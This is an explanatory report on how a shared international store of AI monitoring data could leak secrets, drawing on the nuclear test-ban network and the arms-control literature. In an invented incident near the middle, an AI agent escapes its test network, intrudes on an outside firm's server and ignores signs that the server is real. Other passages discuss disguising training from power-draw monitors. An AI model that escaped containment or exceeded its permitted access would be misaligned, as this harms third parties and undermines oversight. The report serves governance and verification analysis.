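# Confidentiality and Security of Pooled International AI Monitoring Data

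## What would a shared international store of AI monitoring data contain, and who could read it?

A shared international store of AI monitoring data, or "pooled store", would centrally hold records about how states and companies build and run AI systems: how many specialised chips they have and where, which large models they are training, and what has gone wrong. Any state or company whose data enter the store is a "contributor". An international body would hold the store, and its permanent staff, the secretariat, would analyse the records to check whether members are keeping an agreement about AI, or to warn them of a danger that only one of them has seen so far.

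Nobody had built a shared international store of AI monitoring data by December 2026. The closest working equivalent is used to detect nuclear explosions, and it gives unusually broad access to its data.

### The test-ban network as a data system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but has still not entered into force. Its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO in Vienna, already runs the treaty's detection network and has an archive of more than twenty years of data.

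The network is called the International Monitoring System (IMS), and the treaty provides for 337 facilities. The treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, lists them by type: 170 seismic stations for waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations for waves in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations for very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gas, supported by 16 laboratories. Host states own and operate the stations, and the secretariat has authority over the network as a whole.

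CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how a station records a signal, adds a satellite timestamp and a digital signature that would reveal tampering in transit, and sends it to the International Data Centre in Vienna, usually within seconds. Computers there pick out the signals that matter and identify which ones, from stations thousands of kilometres apart, came from the same event. Member states receive automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours, each drawing on more stations than the last. Analysts then review the results and issue a bulletin within two days. Radioactive traces take longer because the wind can take weeks to carry them to a station. The whole system moves only about 30 gigabytes a day.

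The centre supplies the location, time, depth and magnitude of each event, and leaves each state to judge whether it was a nuclear test.

That division of labour only works if the states can see the evidence. Article IV of the treaty, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), requires the secretariat to give every member "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", both raw and processed. Members have this right regardless of how many stations they host, if any. Even when one state asks the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event, the resulting analysis is open to all the others. Members get access through named accounts. Around 2013, the CTBTO allowed each of its 183 member states up to 6 institutions and 28 authorised users, and had more than 1,500 users in about 130 countries.

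Outsiders get much less. A university that wants IMS data for research on whales or volcanoes, for example, has to apply, and CTBTO's *vDec* sets out the terms. As a general rule the applicant must be an organisation, and it must sign a confidentiality contract. It receives only the data its study needs, for a limited period and area. No more than three people may request data under the contract, and the organisation has to state their nationalities. The researchers may publish their findings, but they may not publish the raw data or pass it on to anyone else.

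The treaty combines open access among members with strict language on confidentiality. Article II obliges the organisation to verify "in the least intrusive manner possible" while still completing its work on time, and to request "only the information and data necessary to fulfil its responsibilities". It must also take "every precaution to protect the confidentiality of information on civil and military activities" that it comes across. Members must keep confidential any information they receive in confidence and use it only in connection with the treaty.

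Article IV makes the sharing of information subject to the duty of confidentiality, but these rules conflict little in practice because the stations' measurements, such as seismograms, contain little that a state would want to hide apart from the explosion itself. On-site inspections bring foreigners closer to real secrets, and there the protocol is far more protective. The inspected state may shroud equipment, restrict what the inspectors' instruments measure, and declare up to 50 square kilometres of restricted sites.

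### What an AI version would hold

The basic quantity in any AI store would be compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI. People count it in chips, in chip-hours, or in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run is the process, lasting weeks or months, in which many chips working together produce a model from data. Its size is the total number of operations:

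total FLOP = chips × operations per chip per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Analysts commonly convert AI chips into "H100-equivalents", using Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip as the reference. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a real training run achieves 40 per cent of that rate, 400 chips working for 30 days perform 400 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 operations, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

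The proposed monitoring data fall into three classes: compute, training runs and incidents. An incident report describes a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system, or a near miss. The records in this table are invented examples of entries a secretariat might receive.

| Class | Sample record | Who has the original |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Site 14, State A. Operator: Company B. 2,000 H100-equivalents. Power connection 3 megawatts, average draw last month 2.4. Use: 80% running finished models, 20% training. | Data centre operator; in part the chip seller and the power company |
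| Training run | Run 31, Site 14. Start 3 March. 400 chips for 30 days, about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Purpose: language model for hospital records. | Developer |
| Incident | 19 May. During a security test, an AI agent left its test network and reached an outside firm's server for two hours. Developer has closed the gap and told the firm. | Developer; sometimes the victim |

Some fields are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can count chips by walking through the building. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. MIRI's *Summary*, an overview of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development halted, suggests several ways to find out. Data centres could log their chips' activity for later audit. Inspectors could re-run a fraction of the logged work on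 hardware that both sides trust, or infer the type of work from power draw and network traffic. All of these methods generate more data, and the activity logs would be far more detailed than the single line on "use" in the sample record.

No meter can measure a training run's purpose, so the secretariat has to rely on the developer's statement and can at best check whether it fits the rest of the evidence. Incident reports are even less rigorous, because they are narrative accounts written by people who were often at fault.

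### Who has proposed such collections

The proposals so far are sketches, and they would collect different data. The one closest to the test-ban model came out of a two-day research sprint with about 60 participants, which the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held in April 2026. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) proposes a Global AI Monitoring Network that would gather power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud AI services, and telemetry (automatic readings from the machines) that companies volunteer. Anomalies in these feeds would trigger on-site inspections. The paper puts continuous monitoring first partly because its review of 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate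 of states that inspect each other directly. It sets no rules for who would read the feeds.

MIRI's own proposal is much harsher and more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which states would need approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could not carry out larger ones. The sample run in the table would fall in the monitored band. Some well-known models are already over the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which the draft puts at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. So that compliance could be checked, states would declare and inventory every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, which amounts to a register of the world's AI chips. The cut-off is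 low so that an unregistered cluster could do little forbidden training on its own. On the same 40 per cent assumption as before, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower register. Each of the most advanced chips would have a unique identifier, and producers and resellers would report every transfer of a chip, from the factory to its destruction.

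*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) starts from the 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses to evaluate states. One is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility. Krawec's AI equivalent is a hardware inventory report covering each data centre's chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Companies would submit it privately to a central authority. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no authority has the power to demand such a list. Krawec gives a middling rating to voluntary reports, including reports of incidents and known misuse.

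None of these proposals calls for every member to have access to all the data, as members of the nuclear test-ban organization in Vienna do. Krawec's inventories would stay with the central authority, as states' declarations to the IAEA do. Krawec argues that companies will be more willing to take part if their systems stay confidential. Scher and colleagues would put the agreement under an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, and would give special weight to those two countries' own efforts to verify compliance. They list among their plan's drawbacks that it "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification".

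### Records that someone has to hand over

The caution is due to where the data come from. When a bomb goes off underground, the shock travels through the Earth, and anyone with a good enough instrument in a suitable place can record it without the tester's consent. The IMS collects and standardises evidence that others could gather, at least in part, on their own. The treaty allows states to check on one another with their own satellites and sensors, and to offer the data centre supplementary readings from national stations outside the network. A government that tampered with its own station would risk producing readings that conflicted with those from neighbouring countries.

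Most AI monitoring data are business or state records, such as the number of chips assigned to a training run, its start date and purpose, or an account of what an agent did on someone else's server. Unlike seismic signals, they cannot be picked up from a distance, so a secretariat gets them only if the holder hands them over or lets in an instrument or an inspector. Some activity can be detected from outside. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites, although satellite images cannot show the purpose of a training run. Chip exports also leave customs records. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to do some of this monitoring themselves, as they do with missiles.

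One small part of the CTBT resembles the AI case. Large mining blasts can look like weak nuclear tests, so the secretariat wants to know about them, but only the state concerned has the full details. The protocol therefore asks each state to report any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes of TNT or more, with its location, time, size, type of explosive, configuration and purpose. This report has nearly the same form as a training-run record. Reporting is voluntary, so where the system depends on an owner's own records, the treaty requests them but does not require them.

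A contributor to a pooled store can withhold or falsify an entry, and there may be no second instrument to detect this. Entries may also contain information that was already secret before it was collected for monitoring. Giving all members equal access does a state little harm when the data are seismograms, but with AI monitoring data it could show a rival what the state's companies are building. The test-ban network shows that states which distrust one another can run a common data system for decades, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so with this kind of data.

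Governments have agreed to share little so far. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their AI model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public shared repository. They also commit to sharing information about serious incidents in general terms, but on a joint mechanism they see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Neither agreement commits anyone to hand over records of chips or training runs.

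## What could a competitor or a rival government learn from the data?

The records a secretariat needs to check compliance would also let a reader work out other things, such as when a company will launch its next model or which building matters most to a country's AI industry. "Collateral inference" is learning anything from monitoring data besides whether a member kept the rules, and the harm it does depends on who is reading.

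A competitor wants to know what other companies are building and when they will sell it. A rival state wants to know how its own industry compares, and in wartime it wants the addresses of facilities. Criminals want a way into someone's computers or information they can sell. An insider at the secretariat or one of its suppliers already has access and can sell it to any of the others.

| | Competitor | Rival state | Criminal | Insider |
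|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power use | Spare capacity | Size of the national industry | Little | Share trading on chip demand |
| Locations | Little | Targets for attack or sabotage | Places to steal chips | Sale to a foreign service |
| Training-run records | Size and likely launch date of a model | Pace of progress | Which site holds a valuable new model | Share trading before a launch |
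| Incident reports | Material to embarrass the developer | Weaknesses to exploit; what the models can do in an attack | Weaknesses to exploit | Sale of the weaknesses |

If the pooled store copied the test-ban treaty's rule of equal access, a rival government could read the data without stealing it and pass what it found to its own companies. Anyone without access would need a leak. *How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect AI Transparency* (Suarez and Haie, 2025) lists the usual ways trade secrets escape from a regulator: cybersecurity breaches, human error and poor protection inside the authority.

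### What one line about a training run gives away

The simplest training-run record has a number of chips, a start date and an end date. Suppose 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, work for 90 days (about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) at 40 per cent of their full speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This run used about thirty times that much.

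A reader can estimate the size of the run to within about a quarter either way from a log of chips and dates, even if the record omits the 40 per cent utilisation figure. Guessing 30 per cent gives 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and guessing 50 per cent gives 3.9 × 10^26.

It also gives a rough idea of the money involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so this run would occupy about 100 megawatts. *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the world's AI hardware from public sources, gives a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt. The developer has therefore tied up about $3 billion worth of buildings and equipment for three months. The quality of the model is much less certain, because a developer with better methods gets more out of the same number of operations.

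A competitor could use the end date of a large training run to roughly estimate when the model will be released, after the developer has refined and tested it. Suppose the developer's last three models came out four to five months after their main runs ended. A competitor that sees a run end on 31 May would then expect a launch around October, and could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices in September. A single run is weak evidence of a launch, since the developer may scrap the model or keep it for internal use. The estimate improves with each past launch that the competitor can match to a run. A treaty that requires approval before training, as MIRI's draft does for mid-sized runs, would put the record in the store before the run started.

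### What a year of logs adds

A series of records shows how a developer works. Here is an invented log for a company with 130,000 chips.

| Period | Largest job | Other jobs | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 2,000 chips for 4 days | About 300, all small | 6% |
| March | Four runs, each four times the size of the last | About 80 | 5% |
| April–June | 100,000 chips for 90 days, with a nine-day stop in May | About 60, on the remaining chips | 2% |
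| July | 15,000 chips for 20 days | About 200 | 12% |

In January and February the company is trying out many ideas in small jobs. In March it appears to be testing whether one chosen method still works as the scale goes up, as developers commonly do before committing to an expensive run. A competitor that recognised the pattern would know by the end of March that a large run was coming. Small jobs resume in July, which suggests that the researchers have started on the next model. After two or three such cycles, an outsider could estimate how long the company takes to get from first experiments to a main run. In a country with only one large developer, even a national total would show much of this.

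A reader could also learn about the company's technical problems and spare capacity from the log. The stop in May suggests a fault, probably in the hardware if the run restarted on fewer chips. With only 2 per cent of its chips idle in the second quarter, the company could not have started a second large run, even in response to a competitor's launch. If the store also held power readings, a reader might notice that some chips assigned to a job drew little power, which suggests they were waiting for data or for a slow network.

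Such inferences can be wrong. Site 14, the invented site in the earlier sample record, has a 3-megawatt connection and draws 2.4 megawatts on average, which seems to leave room for another 500 chips at the current power use per chip. But Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity for the large sites it covers, because of idle time and maintenance. By that standard Site 14, at 80 per cent, is already full. A rival with a year of hourly readings would avoid this mistake because it would see how close the peaks came to the limit.

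A thief with only the logs would learn the timing and scale of a developer's research, but little about its content. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the records cloud companies already hold are probably enough to tell what type of work a customer is running and how much compute it takes. Finding out what kind of data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would require access to the customer's code and data. The danger grows when the logs can be matched with other material. Suarez and Haie warn that several datasets that are harmless separately may expose a company's technology when combined.

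### What power draw reveals

Chip logs are reliable only if the operator is honest, so some verification proposals include sensors that the operator does not control. The more information these sensors record for inspectors, the more anyone who stole the recordings would learn.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how much an outsider can learn from electricity alone. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. The chip ran 17 openly available language models, each ten times in ordinary use and ten times in each of three forms of training. It also ran 25 non-AI tasks, including sitting idle.

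A classifier then identified whether each recording showed AI work and, if so, whether the chip was training a model or running a finished one. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data. Training is easy to recognise because each step ends with an update to the model's parameters. Memory speed limits that update, so there is a brief, characteristic drop in power draw. The result hardly changed when the researchers kept only one in every 256 samples.

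Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which the operator disguised training as ordinary use. A classifier trained on other disguises detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguise methods. Under the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, which an extra rule raised to 98 per cent or more. All the recordings come from one chip, so it is uncertain how well detection would work on other hardware, or in a hall where thousands of chips share a power supply.

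A rival might not need such a fast probe. Gargiulo and Kulp describe an earlier 2026 study in which Rahman and Tajdari reliably detected language model training by reading the chip's own sensors once a second, as long as the operator was not trying to hide it. The telemetry that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want companies to volunteer could well include such readings.

Power draw is a much poorer guide to how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

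power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A power meter measures only total power. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so very different workloads can draw the same power. In the worst case measured on Nvidia A100 chips, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in its declared number format. Additional evidence, such as re-running the declared work, reduced that figure to 0.059 under the strictest conditions.

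Kimpson and colleagues had in mind an inspector trying to catch a cheat. The same ambiguity gives an honest contributor some protection against a spy, though probably less, because a spy can assume that an operator with nothing to hide uses ordinary settings.

More detailed signals are far more sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks in which researchers used physical emissions to recover the structure of neural networks and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and its most valuable part. In other attacks on their list, researchers reconstructed users' text from a record of which components a model switched on as it worked. If a secretariat kept the raw recordings from its sensors, and not just the conclusion that a chip was training, those recordings could be the most dangerous data it held.

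### Locations as targets

Data centres became military targets in 2026. Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, early in the Iran war. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, and Iran claimed to have destroyed it (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). In the autumn, Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, carried a warning that further US attacks could put American data centres and AI facilities across the region at risk (*Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia*,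 2026).

Iran did all this without an international register of chips. Large commercial sites and many military sites are hard to hide. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) reports that public mapping platforms show detailed and potentially sensitive information about American bases in the Middle East. An entry in the pooled store for a large, well-known campus would add little to what an attacker can already see online.

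Smaller sites are different, and the war has made them more important. The UAE had planned a single ten-square-mile, 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. It began to revise the plan after Iranian attacks, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the replacement as a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites.

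Dispersal protects a country partly because an attacker has to find every site. A register like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which would cover every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, would list them all. A record of which site is training the newest model would also show the attacker where a strike would do the most damage. An inventory as detailed as Krawec's, which extends to networking and cooling equipment, would show what each site depends on.

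### Incident reports as descriptions of weaknesses

A good incident report explains how something went wrong, so until someone fixes the problem, a reader can use the report to make it happen again.

The earlier sample record describes an invented incident in which an AI agent left its test network during a security test and reached an outside firm's server. Suppose also that the developer had told the agent it was in a simulation, a configuration error had left the agent connected to the internet, and the agent carried on despite signs that the server was real.

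The developer could choose what to disclose in a public statement and when, but a confidential report to a secretariat would probably have to come sooner and reveal more. To be useful, it might name the outside firm, describe the flaw that let the agent in, and state how long the intrusion went unnoticed. A criminal who read the report that week could try to exploit the same flaw. The outside firm would bear much of the risk, although it might not be a contributor and might never have agreed to the report.

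Some parts of a report pose a risk for longer than others. A developer can correct a configuration error in hours, and the victim can repair its software once it knows about the flaw. A model's tendency to dismiss signs that it is acting in the real world is harder to remove and may persist until the developer retrains the model. A hostile intelligence service could exploit that tendency to get the model to attack real systems by presenting the attack as an exercise.

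Delaying reports would reduce these dangers, but other developers benefit most from a report while the problem is still unfixed. A company about to run the same kind of test needs to know immediately that a wrong setting can let a model out of the test environment.

### How much is secret anyway?

A leak does harm only if it reveals more than outsiders can already estimate, and they can estimate a lot about chips and large sites.

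Chip ownership is the best-known part of the data. Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) cite Epoch AI figures in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, are traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese buyers as a group, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the estimates come from chip sellers' financial disclosures, market analysts and press reports, and exclude chips smuggled into China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five largest American owners had over 70 per cent.

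Outsiders know less about where the chips are, but they are learning more. Koopmanschap and Barten state that Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house 15 per cent of the chips. That figure is out of date, and it measures computing power, not the number of chips. It dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 per cent across 86 sites by September 2026. The estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79, and the database had grown to 99 sites.

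Much of this work relies on satellite images of cooling equipment, which most large sites have outdoors because AI chips give off so much heat. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to infer the power and number of the chips inside. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI thinks four out of five of its estimates of a site's computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also covers sites in rival states, and has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known data centre.

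Estimates of who uses the chips are looser. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 2.7 |
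| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 1.3 |

The last column shows roughly how much a competitor could learn from a leak of the true totals. It would learn little new about SpaceXAI, but it would find out whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI or much less, which the public estimates cannot settle. Even the split of compute between research and serving customers is partly known. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025, with a higher share for research the year before.

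The locations of small sites and the identities of data centre tenants are still largely hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above 10 megawatts and doubtful below that, so a 3-megawatt site like Site 14 could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any particular data centre is often secret. A pooled store that matched developers to buildings would reveal who uses each one, which satellite images cannot show.

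Training-run logs are even more private, since a photograph of a roof does not show when a run started or how many chips it used. Yet in many cases another company already has much of this information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what cloud providers collect for billing and other commercial purposes: the types of chip a customer uses, the hours, the network layout, the power draw and the network traffic. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which owns Google DeepMind, so a direct competitor's parent company probably holds a good part of Anthropic's log. Anthropic accepts that exposure because it gets chips in return and has a contract it can enforce in court. If a rival government read the same log in the pooled store, Anthropic would get no chips in return and would have no contract with that government to enforce.

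## Why can data that proves compliance also weaken the state that supplies it?

A state that fully complies with an agreement can still have good reason to refuse inspections. The access that would reassure a rival may also reveal the state's weaknesses, which the rival can exploit in a later conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it has prevented many arms control agreements. They set out to explain why states so seldom allow inspections, which could remove the more obvious obstacle to agreement, the fear of secret cheating.

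### The two conditions for a deal

The model has two states, A and B. B could arm, and A wants to prevent it. In each of many rounds, the two divide something both want, such as territory or influence. A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, which could be an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to invest in arms. Under an arms control deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it a larger share in return. For AI, "arming" would mean carrying out a forbidden training run.

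Even if B stays closed, A has some chance of detecting a secret investment with satellites, spies and intercepted messages. A deal with no other monitoring is possible if and only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (N − P) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, N is what B could expect from the future once armed, P is what B could expect if A caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the attempt. The factor δ is a little below 1 because next round's gains count for less than this round's.

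The left side is what B risks by arming. S is the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both states the cost of arming and conflict, and it is the most A can offer B for good behaviour. B loses S if its arming comes to light, either because the attempt succeeds and B reveals its new strength, or because the attempt fails and A detects it, which A does with probability τ. B must therefore lose at least as much from cheating, on average, as it gains.

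If τ is too low, B can raise it by admitting inspectors or reporting data. The same inequality then applies with the higher τ, and with S and P adjusted because A may now be better placed to punish B. A second condition also comes in, which Coe and Vaynman derive in their appendix and which amounts to this:

X + [λN + (1 − λ)F − k/δ] ≤ T

T is the value of everything the two states have to divide, now and later. X is what A could get by breaking the deal and using what it has learned against B. The expression in brackets is what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly, with F as its fallback if the first attempt fails. Each state will leave a deal that gives it less than its alternative, so a deal can hold only if the two alternatives together are worth no more than T. As B opens further to inspection, X rises, and beyond some point no division of T satisfies both states.

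If B's openness did not improve A's military prospects, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B could keep opening up until detection was likely enough. But A cannot commit to not exploiting what it learns. The appendix also shows that, without a deal, B stays closed even though A already knows B is arming. B's secrecy only protects its position in a conflict. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of what a state is doing.

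### Three levels of detail

An example with invented numbers illustrates how both conditions can matter. Suppose the two states divide something worth 1 in each round, and each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before (δ = 0.9). The total over all rounds is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A forbidden AI programme costs B 0.3 a round and has a 20 per cent chance of success, which would give B 7.5 of the 10. If conflict breaks out first, A can expect 5.5 and B can expect 4, and the conflict destroys the remaining 0.5.

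B's temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.2 × (7.5 − 4) − 0.3 = 0.33. B could get 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.3/0.9 = 4.37 by closing its sites and arming openly. Suppose also that B loses whatever A gains from B's data in a conflict.

| What B reports | Chance of detection (τ) | B's risk against its temptation | What A could get by exploiting the data (X) | X + 4.37, which must not exceed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
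| National totals of chips and computing | 0.30 | 0.20 < 0.33: fails | 5.50 | 9.87: passes |
| Records of every site and training run | 0.95 | 0.43 > 0.42: passes | 6.00 | 10.37: fails |
| Filtered report: whether any run at a site broke the limit | 0.80 | 0.38 > 0.34: passes | 5.55 | 9.92: passes |

National totals cannot prove compliance because B could hide a forbidden run among thousands of permitted jobs. Site records would reveal the run, but they would also expose B, and A would then want at least 6 of the 10. That would leave B with at most 4, which is less than it could get by expelling the inspectors. The temptation figure rises gradually with exposure because the model compares B's gain from successful cheating with what B gets when A punishes it, and a more exposed B gets less when punished.

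The filtered report passes both tests because A never receives most of what it could exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the extreme case, a compliance test whose only output is yes or no. That output is a single bit, whereas the weights of a large model may take up terabytes. An output between these extremes makes the finding clearer than a yes or no does, but it may also leak more.

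### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, explain that the access inspectors wanted also threatened Saddam Hussein's personal security. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and protecting him.

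The United States was meanwhile helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to the regime's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion.

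Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Armies and air forces were harder to check because a country could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use. Inspections could have solved this problem, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it feared that inspections would show France, a friendly power, how little the British guarantee against a German attack was worth.

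During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. The missiles covered by the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty moved on launchers and could escape satellites. The United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, which the Soviet Union refused, and the United States then realised that it could not accept them either. The eventual treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

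*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a radiation detector, developed by treaty experts, that could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. AI has no comparable instrument for detecting potential harm in advance, according to the paper.

The three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that arming a milder trade-off would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman picked the cases for their variety and did not count every negotiation. They also judge the trade-off's severity largely from officials' beliefs, which are hard to separate from whether those officials wanted a treaty. For example, Soviet leaders decided in the mid-1980s that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it, and they may have found that easier to believe because they wanted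 an agreement.

The model also treats arming as a pure cost, which is a serious omission for AI because a large training run produces something that customers pay for. Coe and Vaynman touch on this in a footnote. A ban on all motor vehicles between the wars would have made mechanised armies much easier to limit, but it would also have harmed the civilian economy, a loss their model does not capture. A ban on large training runs would cause the same kind of loss. That loss shrinks the surplus S, so a deal could fail the first condition even with a perfect filter.

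### Where AI compute fits

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe later asked which technologies make the trade-off severe. They compare 24 kinds of military technology by how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more besides the technology itself when it is deeply integrated.

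| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: deals need intensive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no deals |

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the most powerful computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because thousands of advanced chips form a large industrial installation that needs power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain. AI chips would otherwise seem to belong in the bottom right-hand corner, since the same cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, an intelligence agency and an army.

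The difficulty of inspection depends largely on the rule. A ban on military AI is the worst case, because inspectors would have to know what a model is for. A limit on the size of training runs applies whatever the purpose, so inspectors need only distinguish training from ordinary use and large runs from small ones. Under such a rule, compute is more like warships, in that detection is feasible, at least at large sites, and most of the difficulty lies in what else the inspectors would learn.

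How well states could detect large sites without cooperation remains uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single analysis. It shows that outsiders can find sites of that size, but does not establish the smallest site they could find. Few researchers have studied operators who actively hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, where the trade-off would be sharpest.

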